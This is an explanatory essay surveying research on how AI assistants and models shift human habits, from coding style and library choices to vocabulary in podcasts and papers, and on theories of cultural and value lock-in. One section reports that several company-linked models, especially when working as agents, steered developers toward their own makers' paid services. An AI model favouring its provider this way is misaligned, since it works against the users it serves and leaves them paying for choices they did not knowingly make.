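Some loss among top agents is still plausible. In the top fifth, access raised the share of returning customers by 0.9 percentage points, and using the assistant slowed agents' replies later in the chat. Ni and colleagues didn't sort agents by these measures, so luck should distort the results less. They suggest that the assistant disrupted the way top agents handle several chats at once. They doubt that these agents relied on it too much, since top agents used it less than half as often as the weakest agents did. Comparing top agents with and without access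 would give a clearer answer, and the experiment's data allow that comparison.

In the opening stage of the Alibaba chats, agents who used the assistant sent longer messages with a more varied vocabulary. Later in the chat, when they wrote without it, Ni and colleagues found no significant change in the length or vocabulary of their messages. These results give no sign that the agents had started to write like the assistant, though length and vocabulary are crude measures of style and four weeks is a short time.

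### Where the next improvement comes from

At the American company, the most experienced agents at first followed 30% of suggestions and the newest followed 37%. After five months, the two groups followed them about equally often. The most skilled agents increased their use of suggestions as quickly as everyone else, although they gained little from it.

The developer keeps training the tool on top agents' chats, which could become a problem. When a top agent sends a suggested reply, the chat enters the training data as an example of expert work, even though the model wrote the reply. The more often this happens, the fewer new ideas the next version can learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this concern but found no decline during their study. Agents who received later versions gained about as much in their first month as those who received earlier ones.

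Pay may make the problem worse. Bonuses, which managers estimated at 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay, depended on targets such as chats per hour. An agent who spends an extra half-hour finding a better fix may lose part of a bonus, while every colleague who later sees that fix as a suggestion benefits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that companies may need to reward people for contributing to the model's training. One manager told them that some support centres already have skilled agents review suggestions and write better ones.

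New ideas can also come from chats in which agents get no help. The tool made no suggestions on topics where it had too little data, so agents had to work out unfamiliar problems themselves. They also ignored most of the suggestions they did get. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-3 and may find fixes that no agent has tried. A company would still need to check whether those fixes work, and the Alibaba results suggest that customer ratings alone are not enough to judge that.

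### Naming styles in code

The support tool learned from chats with known outcomes, but general coding models learn much of their style from public code, where common habits may not be especially good. Their code becomes an example for the people and AI tools that later work on the same project.

Naming is an easy part of coding style to measure. Programmers can write the same function or variable name in snake case ("max_length") or camel case ("maxLength"). In *code_transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed 22,074 code projects on GitHub that were linked to scientific papers. In the Python projects, the share of function names in snake case rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. When the researchers had language models write or revise code, the models also tended to use snake case more than people did.

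Xu and colleagues call this possibly the first large-scale evidence that language models affect real programming style. That slightly overstates what the data show, because some of the trends began before the models were widely used, and the study didn't measure how much of the code AI had written. Python's official style guide also recommends snake case for functions, so part of the change may be towards a standard that people had already openly adopted.

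Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, studied a broader sample of GitHub projects in six programming languages. They first compared projects from September 2025 whose change notes mentioned an AI tool, such as Claude or Copilot, with projects whose notes didn't. The projects that mentioned AI used longer names in all six languages. In Python, for example, their function names averaged 16.0 characters, compared with 13.7 in the other projects. They also used each language's usual style more often, such as snake case in Python and camel case in Java.

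The two differences may partly be the same. A one-word name such as "load" counts as neither snake case nor camel case. If a model writes "load_config" instead, the name gets longer and the snake-case count rises, even though the programmer would have used an underscore in any two-word name. The same problem affects the trend that Xu and colleagues found.

Tamura and Tsugawa then measured how much naming varied among projects created in the same quarter. They described each project with 27 features, such as the average length of its function names, and calculated the average distance between pairs of projects. For Python, this distance fell by about 20% between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Variety also fell recently in the other five languages, but at different times and by different amounts.

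The timing fits the spread of AI coding tools but doesn't prove that they caused the change. Few developers mention AI in their change notes (the search found such notes in only 4% of new Python projects), so the comparison group probably contains a lot of AI-assisted code too. The study also can't distinguish AI-written code from human code that imitates it.

Local habits have survived so far. In five of the six languages, programmers who had worked on the same project chose more similar names in their code than programmers with only distant connections, even in the most recent projects. Evidently, either a team's existing code still influences its style or people with similar habits tend to work together.

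### The tools a model picks unasked

A change in naming style rarely affects whether a program works. The choice of programming language or library (a package of ready-made code) matters more, because it can affect a program's speed and security and is hard to reverse. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested which languages and libraries eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, use when the user doesn't specify any.

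On 525 Python tasks, each of the eight models used only 32 to 39 different libraries, and all of them used the same three most often. One of these, the numerical library NumPy, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. The prompt told the models to use some outside library, which may have encouraged this, although other wordings produced similar choices. The models also tended to use older libraries. They used pandas, a data-analysis library from 2010, in 58% of the tasks, and never used Polars, a similar library from 2020 whose GitHub following was growing about twice as fast.

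An established library is often a sensible choice, because it has had years of testing and a new colleague is likely to know it. The preference for Python is harder to defend. Twist and colleagues asked models to write the initial code for five projects poorly suited to Python, such as a trading platform that must respond very quickly. Python was the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. No model used Rust, a language designed for speed and safety, for any of the projects.

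The models seemed to recommend better languages than they used. When asked to rank the best languages for the same projects, their top recommendation differed from the language they used most in 33 of the 40 combinations. A beginner who asks which language to use may therefore get better advice than one who just asks for the program, and the second may not realise there was a choice.

### When the model's maker also sells the service

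Some of these choices are worth money to the company behind the model. A program that stores files or translates text often relies on a paid online service, and several AI companies sell such services or have close ties to a company that does. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 20 tasks for which several companies offer comparable services. Ten of the models had ties to one of these companies, such as Google or Amazon, and three had none.

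Models might often choose Google's services because they are popular. The researchers therefore subtracted how often the three independent models chose a company's services from how often that company's own model chose them. If a Google model chose Google 60% of the time and the independent models chose it 40% of the time, the gap would be 20 percentage points.

When the models answered a single request, six of the ten clearly favoured their own company's services. The largest gap was 18.8 points, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gaps were mostly larger when the models worked as agents, building a ten-file project in many steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap rose to 39.2 points, and all seven company-linked models tested as agents favoured their own company's services. Showing the models a list of alternatives didn't reliably reduce the gap. It fell from 51.0 points to 10.6 for Amazon's Nova Pro,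 but rose from 13.1 to 19.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Catal and colleagues stress that their results aren't evidence of intent. A model may have been trained on more documentation from its own company than from others. The reason may not matter much to a developer who ends up paying for the service.

An early choice can also carry over into the rest of a project. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, Google accounted for 90.3% of the choices in four later files that did unrelated jobs. This doesn't prove that the first file influenced the others, because a model that always prefers Google would produce the same figure. A constant preference explains the results for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus less well. It started with an Alibaba service in only about nine of its 200 runs, but in those runs Alibaba accounted for 77.8% of the later choices. That is a small sample, and those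 tasks may have suited Alibaba throughout. Using one company for a whole project can also be reasonable, because it means fewer accounts and bills to manage.

More encouragingly, Twist and colleagues cite early findings by Twist and Zhang that coding agents use a wider range of libraries and are disciplined about adding new ones. These findings needn't conflict with the results on paid services. Twist and colleagues expect the benefit mainly in established projects, where people have already made many of the choices and an agent can follow them. In the test of paid services, the agents started from scratch, so the first file reflected the model's own tendencies.

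## Changes in how whole populations write and speak

The studies of naming styles couldn't distinguish AI-written code from code by people who had picked up the style, and research on ordinary prose has the same problem. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" became much more common in scientific papers. Researchers may have picked up these words from AI text, but the counts also include any that ChatGPT added while polishing an abstract, even if the researcher's own writing hasn't changed.

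Such counts may include AI-generated text, and admissions essays suggest how much. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) cites a survey in which 30% of college applicants had used generative AI to help write their personal essays, and a fifth of those, or about 6% of all applicants, had used it to produce a final draft. On these figures, AI influenced the wording of many more essays than it drafted.

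Speech helps separate the two explanations, because people can't paste AI text into a live conversation. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared 22 million words of unscripted talk from 17 science and technology podcasts before and after 2022. Of 20 words that AI overuses, 14 became more common and six less common, though only five of the rises and two of the falls were statistically significant. Synonyms of these words showed no overall trend.

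The changes were small in absolute terms. "Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, or about one extra use in 80 hours of talk at 150 words a minute, and even that increase could be chance. Some of the change may also reflect the guests on Lex Fridman's long interview show, which supplied about 21% of the words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one.

### A larger test with talks and podcasts

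Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, ran a much larger test, which they have since extended to April 2026. They first needed a list of words that ChatGPT prefers. They took scientific abstracts by human authors and had three OpenAI models polish, improve or clarify them. For each word, they then calculated

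score = ln(odds in the edited abstracts) − ln(odds in the originals),

where the odds are the share of abstracts that contain the word divided by the share that don't. If a word appears in 1% of the originals and 20% of the edited versions, its odds rise about 25-fold and its score is about 3.2. "Delve" came top. In one set of abstracts, GPT-3.5 raised its odds about 380-fold.

The researchers looked for these words in 360,445 academic talks on the YouTube channels of research institutions. "Delve", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous" all became more common after ChatGPT's release. But academics often read from prepared notes, which AI may have helped write.

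They therefore turned to podcasts, starting with 1,407,131 English-language episodes. They kept the 931,450 in which at least two people took turns speaking, then used a program trained on human ratings of how spontaneous recordings sounded to narrow these to 824,634. The program was right about 90% of the time, so some scripted speech probably remains.

A word can also become more common for reasons unrelated to AI. To estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT, Yakura and colleagues used what economists call a synthetic control. For each word, they found 100 others that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids and whose use had followed a similar path over the previous six years. They combined these into a weighted average that tracked the word closely until November 2022, and treated the average's later course as the expected trend. They left out close synonyms, because people who say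 "delve" more may say "explore" less.

The table shows how far the share of episodes containing "delve" was above or below the expected trend.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sports | −7% | Not reported |
| General sample | +9% | −35% |

The rise was clearest in science and technology podcasts (95% interval, 22% to 63%), weaker in the general sample and absent in sports. This pattern fits the idea that people who read more AI text were affected more. When the researchers ran the same analysis on 100 comparison words, none deviated as far from its expected trend as "delve" did.

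Other words rose along with "delve". Of the 36 highest-scoring words, 28 became more common than expected (13 clearly) and eight became less common (two clearly). The typical word in this group peaked at about 50% above its expected level. The researchers also repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released on each of 28 earlier dates, and found no such rise after a typical one.

### What could still explain the rise

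The synthetic control matches words by their past trends, not by how formal they are. If podcasts had more academic guests from 2023 on, formal words like "meticulous" could have risen while the comparison words stayed flat. The test with earlier dates makes this less likely, but can't exclude a change that coincided with ChatGPT's release. Some speakers may also have said "delve" because they were discussing how often ChatGPT uses it.

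Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", and the researchers chose at random which one each player saw. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, players described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 players had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

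This shows that people can pick up words from a chatbot without realising it. It fits earlier signs that people carry over the parts of an example that are easy to reuse. But the players already knew both words, and the test came within minutes. They were also describing the pictures for a future player of the same game, so they had some reason to keep using words that had just worked. The effect was about as large as in studies of conversations between people, so there is no sign that people pick up words more readily from a chatbot than from each other.

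Together, the podcasts and the experiment are good evidence that some people adopted ChatGPT's words, but they can't show how each speaker came across them. A podcast host who never uses a chatbot could have learned "delve" from an AI-polished article or from a guest.

### News in 34 languages

Most of this research covers English, but *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) studied news text in languages from Afrikaans to Ukrainian. Juzek took up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021 in each language, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini the first half of each sentence, and compared its continuations with the journalists' own. In English, the model used "emphasize" in 5,180 continuations, and the journalists used it in 16. Verbs with a similar meaning were among the model's most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

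Juzek then compared how common the 20 most overused words in each language were in news from 2020–2021 and from 2023–2024. They became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight, with an average change of +15.1%. Words that the model and the journalists had used equally often became 4.5% less common on average. The results ranged from +89% in Romanian to −33% in Persian.

The mix of news sites in the collection changes from year to year, and the data don't record which site a sentence came from, so some of these shifts may have nothing to do with how journalists write. The earlier period also coincides with the pandemic, so words such as "captivated", which is on the English list, may have been unusually rare in 2020 and recovered later regardless of AI. Data going back to 2012 for ten languages partly address this concern, because words for emphasis, importance and care were fairly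 steady in those languages until 2022 and then rose. The study still can't show how many of the extra words journalists chose themselves, and Juzek describes the findings as correlational.

### Forty-four years of conference papers

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analyses the full text of 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. It compares papers from 2024–2026 with those from 2021–2023, because the 2024 papers were the first whose authors could have used ChatGPT.

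Words got longer and the writing became denser, as expected if authors used AI or imitated it. But vocabulary became 19% more varied, as measured by how long a text runs before its words start to repeat.

Kosch and colleagues also measured the share of four-word phrases that appeared in more than one of 25 papers drawn from the same year. It averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. They conclude that CHI writing has mostly not become more uniform, and that AI sped up a change that was already under way.

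The second conclusion depends on what one counts. On a standard scale of reading ease, where lower scores mean harder text, CHI papers fell from 32.3 in 2020 to 28.3 in 2023, before ChatGPT could have affected them, and then to 18.6 by 2026. About 70% of the total drop therefore came in the years when authors had ChatGPT. Some of the later drop may come from new authors, because the number of papers almost doubled between 2023 and 2026.

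### More varied words, more similar ideas

Writing can become more varied in vocabulary without becoming more varied in ideas. Suppose one applicant writes that a failed experiment taught her persistence, and another that losing a chess final showed him the value of perseverance. Their essays may share few words and no four-word phrases, but a reader who has seen hundreds of applications will recognise the same idea in both.

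In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues found this pattern when they compared personal statements by 372,793 applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, another version of the paper, says the applicants came from four US universities. Essays written after the release used more varied words, but the sentences within each essay expressed more similar ideas, and different applicants' essays became more alike in content. The changes were largest among applicants from racial and linguistic minorities.

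The before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and, as usual, AI may have written some of the text. But in three controlled experiments, using AI produced the same combination of varied words and similar ideas. In human writing, varied vocabulary tends to go with varied ideas, but the researchers found this link weaker or even reversed in AI writing.

The later essays' richer vocabulary appears to have misled raters, who thought these essays were more creative even when they considered many of them together. An admissions officer who treats a rich vocabulary as a sign of original thinking may therefore reward essays whose ideas are becoming more alike.

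The CHI study counted words and exact phrases, so it could easily have missed whether researchers now make more similar arguments. Even vocabulary doesn't change in a consistent direction. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025) found that vocabulary in online course essays became less varied after ChatGPT's release, although the measure it used also falls when texts get longer. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found that access to an AI writing tool made vocabulary more varied on the petition site Change.org, so varied vocabulary doesn't rule out AI influence.

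### Words that became suspect

In CHI papers, "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 between 2022 and 2024, and reached 1.23 in 2026. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) suggests that authors leave "underscore" in place because it sounds right in an academic paper. Consistent with this, "underscore" became less common in the podcasts in the 18 months after ChatGPT's release, so its rise in papers probably comes more from AI-written sentences than from a change in people's vocabulary.

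Researchers disagree about why the use of "delve" fell. Geng and Trotta (2025) found in *Human-LLM Coevolution* that "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in the abstracts of new scientific papers in April 2024, soon after several studies had named such words as signs of AI. The use of "significant", a more common word that attracts less suspicion, kept rising. Because the decline began before OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-4o, in May, Geng and Trotta think that authors had begun to avoid the suspect words.

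Kosch and colleagues think it more likely that the models changed. *Beyond Via* (2026) confirms that newer models have largely dropped "delve" and "intricate". Both explanations may be right, with authors deleting the words before the models dropped them.

Podcast speakers' use of "delve" fell below the expected trend in all four groups with recent figures, which suggests that people were avoiding the word. If they had only stopped picking it up from chatbots, its use should have drifted back to the trend. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an expected trend becomes less reliable after three years, and people may be using the word less because the newest models rarely use it.

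### Writing to avoid suspicion

The em dash is perhaps the best-known supposed sign of AI writing. In *The Em Dash Is Only an AI Fingerprint If You Didn't Already*, Miranda (2026) describes readers' advice to use fewer dashes because they make the writing look generated. Miranda had learned to use them from William Zinsser's *On Writing Well*, long before ChatGPT. In *Why Did LLMs Steal Our Em-Dashes?*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, a student recalls realising in 2022 that "I wrote like AI", but worrying only when teachers started using AI detectors. *The Hyphen Is Not a Crime* reports that students feel they have to "sanitize" their writing.

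These are anecdotes, and dashes have become more common overall. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) found that the share of new medical papers with an em dash in the discussion section roughly tripled after ChatGPT's release, to almost one in five in 2025. An experiment reported in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) helps explain how dashes can spread even while some writers avoid them. People who edited AI drafts to sound more like themselves removed only 23% of the em dashes and few of the words associated with AI. Meanwhile, careful writers who never used AI may be deleting their own dashes.

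People who avoid AI style use AI output as a reference point, just as people who copy it do. Someone who removes a dash because ChatGPT often uses dashes is basing their punctuation on ChatGPT's, even if they see nothing wrong with dashes and no style guide advises against them. People who don't use AI now have to know what its writing looks like so that readers won't mistake their work for it.

This standard is also harder to follow than a published one, because it changes with the models and people's idea of AI style may be out of date. When Yakura and colleagues had GPT-5 edit scientific abstracts, the edited versions contained "delve" less often than the human originals. Someone who still avoids the word to sound human is writing more like the newer model in that respect.

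## When a copied default becomes hard to change

The word "delve" spread through conference papers but had almost vanished from them by 2026, so habits that people pick up from AI do not always last. But "delve" was unusually easy to notice, joke about and delete. A habit that is harder to notice, such as always stating the thesis in the first paragraph, may last longer.

### Common standards and lock-in

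A shared standard is often useful. Scientists can find the method in a lab report quickly because it is nearly always in the same place, and a programmer who joins a new Python project can read its function names without learning a new style. Many standards are also easy to change. An exam board, for example, can publish a different specimen answer next year.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) use "lock-in" for a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes and stays dominant, while the alternatives become marginal or disappear. Similarity alone isn't lock-in. Thirty essays may share a plan because it was on this year's handout, and next year's class may follow another. Lock-in depends on whether people would switch if they had good reason to.

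A technology can become more useful as more people adopt it, so an early lead may decide which technology wins, even if another is better. The economist W. Brian Arthur called this lock-in through increasing returns. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) extends his idea from markets to social norms, and argues that people's use of AI could settle into self-sustaining habits that leave everyone worse off.

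### Value lock-in

Philosophers use the term on a much larger scale. EA Forum's *Value lock-in* defines value lock-in as a state in which nobody can change the values that determine the long-term future of life from Earth any longer. William MacAskill discusses this danger in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he compares society to hot glass, which is easy to shape until it cools, and describes the historical pattern as "early plasticity, later rigidity" (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, 2022).

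MacAskill worries that advanced AI could end the turnover that has so far kept values changing. People die and their successors disagree with them, but software can make exact copies of itself, and a ruler could build an AI to enforce one set of values indefinitely. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias) that lasting a long time doesn't keep values fixed. Firms, cities and nations outlive their members, yet their values change a great deal, and software also changes and decays.

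In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill concedes that lock-in is hard to define. Defining it as a state that nobody can leave misses cases in which people could change things but never will. MacAskill prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of society becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. MacAskill adds that no sharp line separates lock-in from ordinary path dependence, in which earlier events affect later ones.

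That definition suits school essays fairly well. Their conventions could become much less likely to change, even though any teacher could always ask for a different kind of essay.

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) applied the idea to language models. A model learns from text written by particular communities at a particular time, and may keep reproducing their norms after society's norms have changed. The paper also describes a feedback loop in which people adopt a model's language and their writing then becomes training data for later models.

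*Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that people express values through metaphors, idioms and narrative conventions as well as through stated opinions. An essay's plan can express values too. Suppose two pupils write about whether a town should ban cars from its centre. One opens with "The town should ban cars" and defends that view. The other begins with a shopkeeper who depends on deliveries and a child with asthma, and reaches a qualified conclusion on the last page. The first plan gives more weight to directness and the reader's time, while the second gives more to showing how the writer came to a view.

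An essay can be excellent whether or not its writer hesitates. But if pupils see only essays without hesitation labelled "top band", they may learn that hesitation is a weakness, although no teacher has told them so. AI exemplars may also convey other values. In the trial on money and happiness, people who relied heavily on a model more often stayed neutral, so an AI essay could teach pupils that a mature writer doesn't take sides.

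This would be a very small lock-in by MacAskill's standards, but he argues for preventing smaller lock-ins as well as large ones, to keep society's options open.

### How a default could sustain itself

An AI default would reinforce itself only if people copied it, markers or employers rewarded the copies, enough new work came to resemble it, and later models learned from that work. The evidence for these steps is uneven.

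| Link | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| People copy the default | People who read an AI cover letter gave their next letter a better layout, the most visible feature of the example | Varied lists of AI ideas had little effect on people's later ideas |
| Judges reward it | AI screeners often prefer AI writing to human writing | Graders in Ghana and employers on Freelancer.com came to give it less credit |
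| New work resembles it | Words that models favour spread in papers, news and podcasts | CHI papers came to use a more varied vocabulary |
| Later models learn it | Models trained repeatedly on AI text lose information | Newer models dropped "delve" after it had spread |

People take the last link for granted more often than the others. The research behind it concerns model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose information about the original human text. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes this as a loop in which each generation of models changes the culture that the next one learns from, and warns that people may not notice the loss.

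*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) distinguishes model collapse, in which AI text enters the training data directly, from a loop in which people act on AI advice and later models learn from what those people did. A student who reads an AI essay and then writes every word of her own essay herself is part of the second loop. Removing AI-generated text from the training data wouldn't remove her essay, even if it follows the AI's plan exactly.

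Newer models used "delve" less even after the word had spread, which suggests that neither loop closes automatically. Developers choose the data and ratings that shape a model, and can correct a habit that has become embarrassing. They have less reason to correct one that nobody complains about, such as putting the thesis first.

Including people may also add variety. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites experiments by Shiiku and colleagues in which groups repeatedly revised stories. AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better.

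No study seems to have followed a single default through the whole loop. *The social consequences of AI delegation* calls the long-run effects on behaviour unknown. They will depend partly on how few companies supply the models, how similar the models' answers are, and how often people act on those answers. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) says that models could preserve today's norms, but treats the models' effect on cultural diversity as an open question. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* suggests that writing assistants may gradually narrow the range of styles people use.

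### Counting the same evidence twice

Qiu and colleagues built a mathematical model to show how such a loop could trap a whole population. In the model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Everyone keeps taking measurements, each with some random error. The people don't talk to one another. They tell the AI their current estimates and how confident they are, and the AI combines these reports and announces its own estimate. Each person then combines the AI's estimate with their own measurements and reports again.

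Everybody mistakenly treats everybody else's report as new, independent evidence. Suppose Ana has measured the number as 10 and tells the AI. The AI moves its estimate towards 10 and announces it. Ana takes this as confirmation, though the estimate partly reflects her own report. She becomes more confident and reports that to the AI, which counts her evidence again.

Trust determines how strong this echo is. If the AI's trust in a person is 0.1, it treats her report as containing a tenth of the evidence she thinks it does. Let λ1 be the AI's trust in each person, λ2 each person's trust in the AI, and N the number of participants, including the AI. A round trip takes two steps. The AI adds up N − 1 reports, each multiplied by λ1, and each person then multiplies the result by λ2. If everyone starts with one unit of evidence, the echo that each person hears after one round trip is therefore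 (N − 1)λ1λ2 units. The critical threshold is

(N − 1)λ1λ2 = 1.

At or below the threshold, people's beliefs eventually converge on the true value. Above it, the probability that they converge is zero. With 100 people and one AI, N − 1 is 100, and a small change in trust is enough to cross the threshold.

| Trust in each direction | (N − 1)λ1λ2 | Echo of one unit after ten round trips | Do beliefs converge on the truth? |
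|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.12 | Yes |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 6.7 | No |

In the first case, each echo fades and new measurements eventually settle the question. In the second, the echoes grow exponentially while evidence from new measurements accumulates at a steady rate. The earliest measurements then dominate, and people become so confident that later ones hardly change their minds.

The theorem counts a belief as false even if it is only slightly off, so the group's final error can be small. For 100 people with trust of 0.11, the equations give a typical final error of only 2% to 3% of the typical error in a single measurement. The group gets stuck very near the right answer because its early belief averages many independent measurements. The error could be much larger if people's first measurements all shared a bias, as they might if everyone had learned from the same example. The group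 would also struggle to adjust if the true value changed, since it has almost stopped learning.

Reaching the threshold also depends on how the AI combines reports. With a million users, trust of just over 0.001 in each direction would be enough for lock-in. But an AI that averages people's reports gives each one less weight as their number grows. If it gave each of 100 reports a weight of 0.01 and people trusted it at 0.5, the result would be 100 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is below the threshold, and adding more people wouldn't change that. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to reduce their trust as groups grow, so a large population doesn't guarantee lock-in. Fact-checking, and abilities that a model acquires without learning from people, could also work against lock-in.

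### Simulated believers and real users

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people with different opinions on a topic from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played a supposedly expert authority that actually drew its view from the group. In each round, the authority stated a combined view, and the simulated people updated theirs according to how much they had been told to trust it.

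Opinions converged on all four topics. Across eight runs, they ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one run, opinions that started in two opposing camps were tightly bunched after 200 rounds. But every "person" was the same small model following instructions to trust an authority, and none saw new evidence or talked to a friend. The simulation shows that the mechanism can work in words as well as numbers, but it is weak evidence of how quickly real people would converge.

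The researchers looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' own messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They counted a set of messages as diverse if two concepts picked at random tended to be far apart on the tree. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

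The diversity of these concepts fell over time in people's messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. When the researchers included all concepts, diversity fell for both models, but when they also removed suspected automated use, it rose for GPT-3.5. Diversity tended to fall with use among people who had many conversations and rise among those who had few, perhaps partly because people who found ChatGPT unhelpful stopped using it.

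The more specific prediction was that diversity would turn downwards whenever a new version of a model, trained on more recent human data, replaced the old one. On the main measure, this happened after all three updates in the data. The other measures gave less consistent results for one of the updates. Among the heaviest 1% of users, six measures all pointed to lower diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

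The pattern is suggestive but has several possible explanations. Changing the version can alter what people find the chatbot useful for, and people may settle into a few regular uses without changing their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues say they don't yet know why the drops occurred and call for randomised experiments. Their data also measure which concepts people mention, so they can't show whether anyone's idea of a good essay has narrowed.

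### Standards have no true value

The model fits questions such as the boiling point of a liquid better than it fits essay standards, because no measurement will reveal the correct position for a thesis statement. The model assumes that a true value exists, that each person gets independent evidence about it, and that people fail by settling on a different value.

Even if nobody miscounts evidence, a convention can become hard to change simply because people are rewarded for following it. Suppose markers give up to 5 extra points to familiar essay forms, in proportion to how common they are. If 80% of essays put the thesis first and the other 20% are exploratory, thesis-first essays get 4 extra points and exploratory essays get 1. Even if exploratory essays would score 2 points higher without the bonus, a student who writes one still gets 1 point less than her thesis-first classmates, so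 she has no reason to switch on her own.

If only 60% of essays put the thesis first, the advantage reverses. The thesis-first form earns 3 points, while the exploratory form earns 4, with 2 for familiarity and 2 for its other merits. The tipping point is 70%. Students have a reason to switch to the thesis-first form when its share is above that, and a reason to abandon it when its share is below. The form a class settles on therefore depends on the share it starts with, and a batch of similar AI exemplars could move a class past the tipping point.

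This is close to Arthur's idea of increasing returns, and it explains why a convention can be fragile yet hard for any individual to change. If markers agreed to ignore familiarity, the exploratory form would immediately be worth 2 points more.

Other recent models include changing conditions. In one, from *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), everyone has a personal AI assistant. The assistant continually estimates its user's values from their past behaviour and pulls the user towards that estimate. Meanwhile, the values that work best in society drift, and the user tries to keep up.

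Because the assistant's picture is always somewhat out of date, it slows the user down. When society drifts at a steady speed, the equations give

lag with AI ÷ lag without AI = 1 + (strength of the AI's pull ÷ speed at which the AI updates).

With the paper's default settings, both numbers are 0.1, so the assistant doubles the lag. An assistant that updated four times as fast would increase it by only 25%. Users may not notice the added lag, because in this model they decide how much to use the assistant by how well it agrees with them, and the two still agree when both are out of date in the same way.

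The Google DeepMind researchers call the danger value lock-in. But in their basic equations for one user, the user always catches up eventually if society stops changing. A strongly influenced population seemed trapped after a sudden shock in one simulation, but that simulation ran for only 150 steps. "Delay" is probably a better word for this effect, although a long enough delay can do much of the same harm.

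The lag might appear in essays if markers began to value personal experience more because polished impersonal prose had become easy to produce. Chatbots that had learned from older essays would then keep offering students impersonal ones. The comparison is loose, since a chatbot's sample essay reflects many people's writing rather than one user's history.

Updating an AI faster may not make a copied default easier to change. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which each person receives one clue about an unknown fact at the start, then learns from social contacts and from an AI that trains on everyone's current beliefs. If the AI updates too quickly, it mostly absorbs beliefs that it has already influenced, along with any excess weight that a large, close-knit group already had. No way of weighting the training data then reliably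 improves what people learn across different kinds of society, but some weightings do if the AI updates slowly enough.

The two models reach different conclusions because they assume different goals for the AI. Tomašev and colleagues want it to follow values that change, so old data are the problem. Acemoglu and colleagues want it to combine a fixed set of clues, so the problem is data that the AI has affected. Writing standards may involve both problems. A model that never updates would preserve the conventions of its training data, while one that updates constantly might learn from the work of students who had just copied it.

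Acemoglu and colleagues also find that several local AI systems, each trained on people who know about a particular topic, reliably improve learning. Replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one topic. This partly supports the worry about many schools relying on one model's idea of a good essay, but the finding again depends on the assumption that there are facts to get right.

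### A machine's strategy that people kept

Lasting influence from a machine can also be good for people. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* with a puzzle that people usually solve badly. Players made ten moves through a network of nodes, gaining or losing points with each move. The best routes began with several losses of 50 points, which led to repeated gains of 400. Most people avoided the early losses and never found the large gains.

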